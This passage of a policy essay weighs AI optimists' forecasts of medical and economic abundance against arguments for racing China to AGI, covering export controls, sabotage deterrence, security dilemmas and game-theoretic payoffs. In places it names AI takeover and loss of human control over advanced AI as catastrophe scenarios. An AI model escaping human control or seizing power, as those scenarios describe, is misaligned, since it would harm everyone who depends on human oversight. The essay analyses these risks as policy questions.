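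Amodei gives the most detailed forecast. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. He expects that once it exists, biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that a few new techniques, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that the main shortage is of talent, and that a huge number of AIs with that talent could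 make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

From this he derives results that include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, the prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more. That is a larger drop than a century of ordinary progress compressed into a decade would bring, since a decline of 2 percent a year for a hundred years would cut the death rate by about 87 percent.

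For poor countries, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. He says this will not happen by default. Even at that rate, it would take about the full ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, 20 percent growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level. Population growth would reduce both figures.

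### Different conclusions about regulation

The four men draw different conclusions from these hopes. Andreessen denounces attempts to regulate technology in his manifesto, and he treats any slowing of AI as a harm in itself.

Amodei argues for concentrating on the dangers because he thinks market forces will bring most of the benefits whatever anyone does, while the risks depend much more on people's choices. If so, an extra researcher does more good working on safety than on speed. An advocate of speed could reply that the benefits might still come late, even if they are certain. Amodei wants to remove some rules because he thinks bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but his company also supported a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans.

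Altman says developers should first solve the alignment problem, which he describes as getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, with society setting "broad bounds" on its use. He does not explain what should happen if developers have superintelligence ready before they have solved alignment.

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg asks for faster approval of new treatments and fewer restrictions on the data that American companies can train on, but he would keep export controls on chips. He also proposes that AI companies give the government partly trained models, so that officials can find and fix security weaknesses without delaying a release. Meta's independent directors would approve the company's safety criteria. He warns against delaying American models "even by a month" because of foreign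 competition, not because patients would have to wait.

Andreessen is the only one of the four who argues directly from abundance that nobody should slow AI down. A person can consistently want faster approval for medicines and slower approval for AI models, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug but may not be able to withdraw an AI system that has escaped human control.

### Whether the benefits are arriving

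Altman's forecast for 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November, working with Claude models the company had not released.

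The work is also cheap. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, after giving a model about 4,000 to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent, and estimates the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the whole project would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for work at the frontier.

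This work has not yet led to any cures. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas, since advances in mathematics eventually lead to advances in science and technology. Aaronson, a computer scientist, welcomes the results but also wants his colleagues to press AI companies on pacing their progress.

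The economy shows much less change. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure, but it is an annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow if one quarter's pace lasted for a year. The rise in the quarter itself was about 0.9 percent. In manufacturing, the annualised rate was only 0.3 percent.

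Altman reported in 2025 that scientists were telling him AI made them two or three times more productive. Such gains may not show up in productivity figures for the whole economy, since scientists are a tiny part of the workforce and a faster experiment may take years to become a product. Those figures are also a poor measure of medical progress, because a patient who survives cancer adds little to output per hour. They can also lag far behind a new technology. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the second half of the 1990s.

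AI has produced measured benefits in medicine, but they are modest next to the promises. The MASAI trial in Sweden enrolled more than 100,000 women and compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI-supported screening detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Finding more cancers does not always save lives, though, since some would never have caused harm. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. In a 2025 trial, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

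Amodei can explain why mathematics should be so far ahead. He asks how much more intelligence would help each field and what else is in short supply. Mathematicians need no laboratories, patients or permits, and a computer can check their proofs, while drug developers need all three and then have to wait for the trial. The results of 2026 therefore fit his theory, but they are weak evidence for his medical forecast. They show that AI can supply ingenuity, but not how much a lack of ingenuity was holding medicine back.

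### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Some critics want the cures without the race to build advanced AI. One is Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the rush to superintelligence. He responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for a pause and saying that "controllable AI tools" could bring the breakthroughs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

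The medical evidence mostly supports Aguirre's argument. The Swedish screening system only reads mammograms, and Insilico built its software to find drugs. AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. None of these systems can do general tasks such as writing an email, and none could take over a government.

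Amodei also admires AlphaFold, but he thinks people who see AI as a tool for analysing data have misunderstood what he is promising. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods of measurement. If a few new techniques drive most progress in biology, specialised tools will speed up the work between those discoveries but seldom make them. Mathematics in 2026 offers some support for his view, because Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose system that people also use to write letters and code.

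But that example also supports Aguirre's case. The models that did this work already exist, and biologists could keep using them during a pause on training stronger ones. People would therefore lose only what stronger models would let them do beyond what they can do now, and nobody has measured that difference. It might be small for several years if laboratory work and trials are the main limits on medical progress. If Amodei's tenfold acceleration needs a much more capable system, the difference could be most of a century's medical progress. Either way, Andreessen's claim that any slowdown will cause deaths is too strong, because the effect depends on which part of AI development slows down.

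### From invention to the patient

Amodei accepts that a cure helps only the people who can get it, and he is less confident that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent things. Corrupt governments may stand in the way, and people may distrust a treatment that works. He guesses that, with a huge effort by charities and governments, perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Unlike the planners Popper feared, he refuses to force the benefits on people who do not want them.

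The other optimists rely more on supply and competition to spread AI's benefits. In a passage of "The Intelligence Age" that Siegler quotes, Altman argues that the way to get AI to as many people as possible is to make computing power cheap. He warns that if companies build too little, AI will become something that nations fight wars over and mostly a tool for the rich, according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). This turns the worry about distribution into another reason to build quickly. The argument is plausible for the price of AI, but cheap AI does not fund the nurses or refrigerated trucks that may also be needed to deliver its benefits.

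AI for Less Suffering notes that Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value. The estimate is good evidence that inventors do not keep everything, but weaker evidence about who gets the other 98 percent, which could go mainly to customers in rich countries. It also comes from an economy in which competitors could copy an invention, and a company or state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop them from doing so.

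Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction, which in his view would direct it to whatever people find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people can pay, so a rich man making a holiday film could outbid a village clinic asking about a sick child. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote a critic who thinks only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems. Meta would certainly gain, but the critic goes too far, since people also get something from a free tutor.

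Faster invention still has value when distribution is slow. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and it saved a great many people before the last natural case in 1977. But distributing existing treatments faster could also prevent some of the deaths cited in the opportunity-cost argument. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although doctors already know how to prevent and treat it.

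## The case for speed from rivalry with China

Zuckerberg's worry about foreign competitors belongs to a different argument for speed, that a democracy has to reach advanced AI first because otherwise an authoritarian state will. Nearly everyone who makes this argument means the United States and China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but set it out carefully. They find four premises behind it:

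1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing to AGI, or is likely to start.

People who accept all four premises conclude that a country should avoid slowing its own developers and try to slow everyone else's. The premises appeal to national self-interest, so a strategist in Beijing could use them equally well. To show that the United States in particular should win, advocates of that view have to add that American dominance would be much better for the world than Chinese dominance.

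Some advocates also think slowing down would do little for safety, because safety researchers need powerful AI systems, first to study and later to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even a perfectly obedient AI would leave other dangers in place, such as a war started by the side that is about to lose the race. Preventing such a war takes diplomacy, and a race leaves less time for it. They add that a safety test is of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails it.

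The most official version of the argument is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are different thresholds, and a programme could reach the first long before the second. According to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), both parties wanted to outcompete China, while the Trump administration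 and Congress had little intention of regulating AI companies.

### How the promise becomes a threat

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). He thought China's leaders saw AI purely as a means of controlling their population. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) reports that he closed by urging companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", and summed up the goal as "We win, they lose."

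The hope for an AI utopia and the warning about China rest on the same belief about what AI will be able to do. A system capable of tutoring every child, for example, could also be used to monitor every adult. People who expect more good from AI in their own country's hands therefore have reason to fear more harm from it in a rival's.

Aschenbrenner describes that harm in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. A dictator with superintelligence could have millions of robot police, AI systems that check each citizen for signs of dissent, and lie detectors that rarely fail. Dictators have always needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse to shoot, but robots programmed to obey would not refuse, so a dictatorship could last for ever. If it also ruled the world, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

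Treating defeat by China as comparable to extinction changes which risks people should accept. Suppose a year's pause would cut the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points but raise the chance of permanent Chinese rule over the world by 5. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the pause, while someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad should support it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view with a table of payoffs. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both sides race and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the 2 to a 1 to account for the dangers of a joint race, but racing is still the better choice. That changes only if a joint race is worse than letting the rival win. They think it might be, because extinction may be worse than a rival's dominance.

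The argument therefore depends heavily on how bad defeat would be, and advocates have some evidence for their fears. Aschenbrenner points to China's detention of Uyghurs in camps and its suppression of Hong Kong. But he also writes that he does not know what China's leaders intend, and that they might leave other countries alone. Permanent global tyranny requires four things, all uncertain: that China wins, that winning gives it enough power to rule everyone, that it wants to, and that its rule then never breaks down.

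Aschenbrenner defends democracy much as Popper did. He doesn't claim to know the right values, and wants a society that can experiment and correct its errors. But he also thinks superintelligence would let its owners "lock in their grand plan for humanity", and that hardly anyone could resist the temptation. If he is right, American presidents would be unlikely to resist it either.

Amodei takes this problem more seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he ranks those who might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies further down the list. He worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and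 he would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. It is a good rule, but governments would have to apply it to themselves. They tend to ask for exceptions in emergencies, and a race for survival would be an emergency.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. He thinks developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control what they are building. A two-year lead would leave enough time for this, but a two-month lead would not. The current American lead is roughly four to nine months, which is closer to two months than to two years. A government would also find it hard to use that lead for a pause. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, pausing for six months with an eight-month lead would give up most of the advantage it had raced for.

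### Keeping chips from China

Amodei thinks refusing to sell chips and chip-making machines to China may be the most important single step democracies can take. He calls the chips and machines the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and he expects the decisive period to fall within those years. Some opponents of export controls say that America wins when the world runs on American technology. He compares selling chips to China on those grounds to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

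The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted stronger enforcement, with more agents and technical experts at the office that polices exports. It also proposed a task force to find ways to limit both China's development of dangerous technologies and its access to them.

Aschenbrenner calls the export controls on chips "incredibly prescient", but he gives some of the best reasons to doubt they will be enough. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. But manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, even if the chips cost three times as much to make, the data centre would cost at most about a quarter more. China is also much better at building power stations. In a decade it added roughly as much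 generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner could not settle how many chips China would be able to make. Amodei's case depends on China making too few for several years. If that holds, the value of the controls depends mainly on when AGI arrives. They could be very effective if Lifland and colleagues are right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If AGI takes twenty years, China has time to build its own chip industry and a strong reason to do so.

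Export controls also reduce the abundance that AI could bring. A chip that could train a hacking system could also help a hospital in Wuhan read mammograms, and an exporter can't sell it for only one of those uses. Still, blocking sales is a mild form of coercion, and a government can later allow them again.

### A coalition with benefits to share

Export controls are part of a larger plan that Amodei proposed in 2024 and called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI systems quickly and keep adversaries from doing the same. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the rest would become isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer and giving up the contest. Amodei describes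 this as his current guess at the best approach and admits it would be very difficult.

He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Sharing AI carries the same risk, because a system that helps design vaccines may also help design pathogens.

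The coalition can use AI's benefits as an incentive only if it can withhold them. Amodei writes that the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does, so denying them a cancer treatment would punish patients for a policy they cannot change. The same would happen in a poor dictatorship whose rulers refused the terms, although Amodei considers it a moral imperative that poor countries share in AI's benefits. The coalition could exempt medicine, but it would then give up one of its most attractive incentives.

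The plan also looks different to China's leaders. Amodei hopes it could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke apart. In his 2026 essay, Amodei goes further and suggests that autocracy may no longer be acceptable anywhere once powerful AI exists. He also wants to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Aschenbrenner would instead promise China non-interference once the United States was winning. A Chinese leader who had read both men might well doubt the promise and conclude that losing would mean the end of his government, which would give him the same reason to race as Aschenbrenner.

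In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the whole strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China, mainly because nobody knows how to control AGI and even the winner would lose. *Current Affairs* objects to the coalition's membership. It accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and of arming an American government that had just invaded another country.

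The second criticism is partly unfair to Amodei, who ranks democracies second on his own list of dangers. But his remedies are laws, oversight and international norms, which take years to build, and the coalition is supposed to gain its military superiority before they are in place.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A government that cannot get ahead might try to stop anyone else from doing so. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then tamper with training runs or attack the computers, and finally bomb the data centres. In an interview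 with The Washington Times (2025), Hendrycks compares the idea to Cold War nuclear strategy.

Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that superintelligence could be decisive, but they draw a different conclusion from the commission's. They warn that a Manhattan Project for AGI would invite attack, because a rival that expected to be dominated permanently would be unlikely to wait for it to finish. Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to their proposal in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, also thinks a country in that position might consider preventive action, including war. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues for racing, because the more convincing their claim that the winner will dominate everyone, the more reason a rival that expects to lose has to attack first.

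The proposal has problems as a way of keeping the peace. AI improves gradually, so governments may disagree about when a project has become a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. They may also fail to notice such a bid, because researchers can find a better way to train models without building anything a satellite could see.

It is also not always clear who has attacked. The political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), points out that an airstrike would be obvious but a cyberattack or other covert sabotage might not be. Threatening to retaliate is therefore a poor way to deter such attacks. Training runs also sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that already feared sabotage might blame a rival for a software bug.

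Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, so she suggests that a faster race could be safer if it were also more open. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing gives developers a reason to keep their research secret. A faster race might therefore shorten the period of uncertainty but make the uncertainty worse while it lasts.

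Sabotage might still be an option as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence could discourage racing, though they put more hope in cooperation. But a threat of sabotage would be a threat to attack a nuclear power's territory, possibly over a project whose purpose was unclear.

### Whether a lead gives lasting power

All these measures make more sense if a lead in AI can become lasting dominance. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe the prize differently. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", which need not mean control of the world, while Aschenbrenner expects that rivals won't be able to resist at all.

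Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a war as lopsided as the Gulf War of 1991, because AI researchers would compress decades of military progress into those years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were dug in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

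But the coalition won with weapons that already existed and that its soldiers had trained to use. A country with an eight-month lead in AI would have to turn its new designs into working weapons before its rival caught up. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that an intelligence explosion could widen even a small gap between the leader and the follower. But the follower could keep up by stealing the leader's model. On a five-point scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about 2 or 3, while only level 5 would keep out a determined, well-funded state. Until security improves, a race may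 mostly advance both sides. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor, so he wants to lock down the laboratories.

James Fearon, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a large lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To overcome this deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

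Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could produce sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Fearon replies that thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. Meanwhile, the defender could add decoys, smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, or choose its moves by tossing a coin in a closed room, which no AI system could predict, however intelligent.

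Amodei is less confident in deterrence. He thinks AI might find the submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect a launch. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda, so that no single moment seemed to call for a nuclear response. He accepts that all this may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

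Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If people may credit AI with any power that physics allows, they can come up with endless threats and no defence against them. He thinks the rational response would then be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. This seems right, and it is a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose case depends on AI being strong enough to defeat a nuclear power but still safe in American hands.

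Fearon's argument may have a weak point. He expects nuclear forces to protect their radio links with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes, but an AI system might find a mathematical weakness in the encryption.

The printed codes could remain secure, because nobody can break a message encrypted with a secret, truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. But a government that found such a weakness might keep it secret and use it against messages without that protection.

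The advantage might not last long, since a rival's AI could find the same weakness. If an American system found it first and Chinese developers were eight months behind, the United States could have months to protect its own networks and, if it chose, to read other countries' messages. The Allies gained a similar advantage by breaking Germany's Enigma cipher, which helped them a great deal but was not enough to win the war by itself.

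Conquering a country is also easier than governing it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even with "wonder weapons," powerful states would face limits on what they could achieve by force. The United States overthrew the Taliban within weeks in 2001, and twenty years later the Taliban were back in power. Robot police might remove some of those limits, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear. But the attacker would first have to get them into the country, and a nuclear power could threaten to retaliate before they arrived.

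Countries without nuclear weapons have more to worry about. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. That is a good reason for the United States to spend on defence, and perhaps to keep limiting chip sales to China, but a much weaker reason to risk human extinction. A country that came second in this kind of contest could still deter an invasion and would have time to catch up.

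## The case that talk of a race is mistaken and brings the race about

Even if coming second would be a disaster, a country has a reason to race only if somebody else is trying to come first, or soon will be. Several researchers, many of them at the University of Cambridge, doubt that China is trying to come first. They also think that people who keep saying it is could prompt it to start.

### Talk of a race and an actual race

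Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. In an actual race, developers might neglect safety and governments might come closer to war. But the description can do harm even without an actual race. A minister who believes that national survival depends on finishing first will probably see a proposal for joint safety research as a way of helping the enemy. They thought the talk of a race had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

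Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay in a 2026 Springer volume. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the race to AGI he can find is mostly between American companies.

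In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he finds it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He also worries that officials in the same government mean different things by "winning". Some expect superintelligence. Others think it is a fantasy but support some of the same policies because they want to stay ahead in an ordinary but strategically important technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed that much about what a nuclear weapon could do.

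Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, traces American talk of an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later decided the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for measures including new data centres and looser copyright rules.

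*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that governments should regulate their own developers as little as possible because nothing matters more than staying ahead of the adversary. The paper finds people using the argument in China as well as the United States.

People can profit from a warning that is true, as burglar alarm companies do when they warn about burglars. Much of the case against the race story also comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and people who have written with him, so it has fewer independent sources than it appears to.

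### How a false claim could become true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough depositors believe a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, so whoever started the rumour seems to have been right.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose American leaders declare a race to AGI while China mainly wants to get AI into its factories and hospitals. They speed up their own developers and stop selling China the best chips, and they may sincerely regard both steps as defensive. Chinese leaders cannot see those motives, but they can read the first line of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance", and they have to consider what it would do with that dominance. So they gather the country's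 computing power into a state project, keep the best models secret and order their researchers not to travel abroad. American intelligence agencies then correctly report that China is racing, and both countries cut the time they allow for safety tests.

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and around the end of the decade the Soviet Union overtook it. The Soviets had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962,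 so the false alarm was at most one cause of their buildup.

Domestic politics can keep such a contest going, as Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, argues in an anthology described in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Rendall and colleagues add that in earlier arms races, groups with inside information and a stake in tougher policies exaggerated foreign threats.

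In AI, the best evidence for this mechanism concerns chips. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials' worry in 2021 and 2022 that China might reach AGI first led to the sweeping export controls of October 2022. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter controls push a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

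But China was responding to export controls rather than speeches. Any country that lost its main supplier of an important product would try to make its own, whether or not it wanted superintelligence.

There is also a little evidence about the speeches. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. One Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. That is awkward for critics of race talk, because Beijing may be as suspicious of an American who proposes a pause for everyone as of one who proposes to win.

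Ó hÉigeartaigh's position also has a tension. Americans have been announcing this race for nine years, and if China still has not joined it, the announcements cannot be a very powerful cause. He could reply that they had little effect while Chinese leaders thought AGI was remote, and will have much more once those leaders change their minds. That would make the talk more dangerous now than it was in 2017.

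### Three dangers of an actual race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: a rival could overtake it, the contest could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of the AI. Racing is supposed to prevent the first danger but could bring it about. If China was not already trying to build superintelligence, an American rush to build it could give China a reason to try, and the United States might not stay ahead.

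War could start in several ways besides a deliberate strike on a rival's data centres. A nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to AI so that nobody could disarm it by surprise. The Soviet Union built a similar, partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Governments also find AI much harder to measure than missiles, so two countries might each enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

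Rendall and colleagues are less sure about preventive war. They suspect many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But they point out that the same disbelief would leave governments unprepared for an AI system that escaped control.

They consider this third danger the worst. A race would take time and researchers away from safety work and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to cooperate on it. It might take only one careless developer. A 2020 study found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues also quote Hendrycks and his co-authors, who fear that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. (In *The Manhattan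 Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive similar dangers from the assumptions that lead people to favour racing.)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such dangers add up. They list five kinds of catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: an AI takeover, tyranny by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that eventually cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users ask. Finding an AI takeover far-fetched is little reason to dismiss the others. If each had a 3 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent.

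An advocate of racing could accept all this and say that most of the risk comes from AGI itself, which somebody will build anyway. The decision then depends on how much risk the race adds. If it raised each of those chances from 3 percent to 4 percent, the total would rise by about 4 percentage points. That is a lot of added risk to accept for a modest advantage, but perhaps not to avoid permanent tyranny.

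### Whether one country's choice changes the other's

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table of payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Their best reply is that this justifies racing only if the rival's choice does not depend on one's own.

Their original scores were 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the rival does. If an American decision to race would make China 90 percent likely to race too, racing has an expected score of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4, or 2.2. If American restraint would leave only a 20 percent chance that China races, restraint has an expected score of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, and is the better choice. If that chance is 30 percent, restraint scores 2.1 and racing is better again.

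Restraint is the better choice if the chance that China will race is below about 27 percent. If the dangers of a joint race reduce its score from 2 to 1, the threshold rises to about 57 percent, so restraint would be better even if China were slightly more likely than not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so these thresholds should not be taken literally. But a country that can influence its rival should not treat that rival's choice as fixed.

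Some critics of racing accept that it may be right against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think cooperation or deterrence could change what the opponent does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* states the opposing view as a "race thesis", which holds that racing is America's best bet even after accounting for the reactions it provokes. To defend this thesis, advocates would need to show that China would race almost regardless of what the United States did.

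### What China is trying to do

China's published plans give little support to the claim that it is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its fullest national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its main purposes are to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording commits the government to very little. Transformer also finds no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

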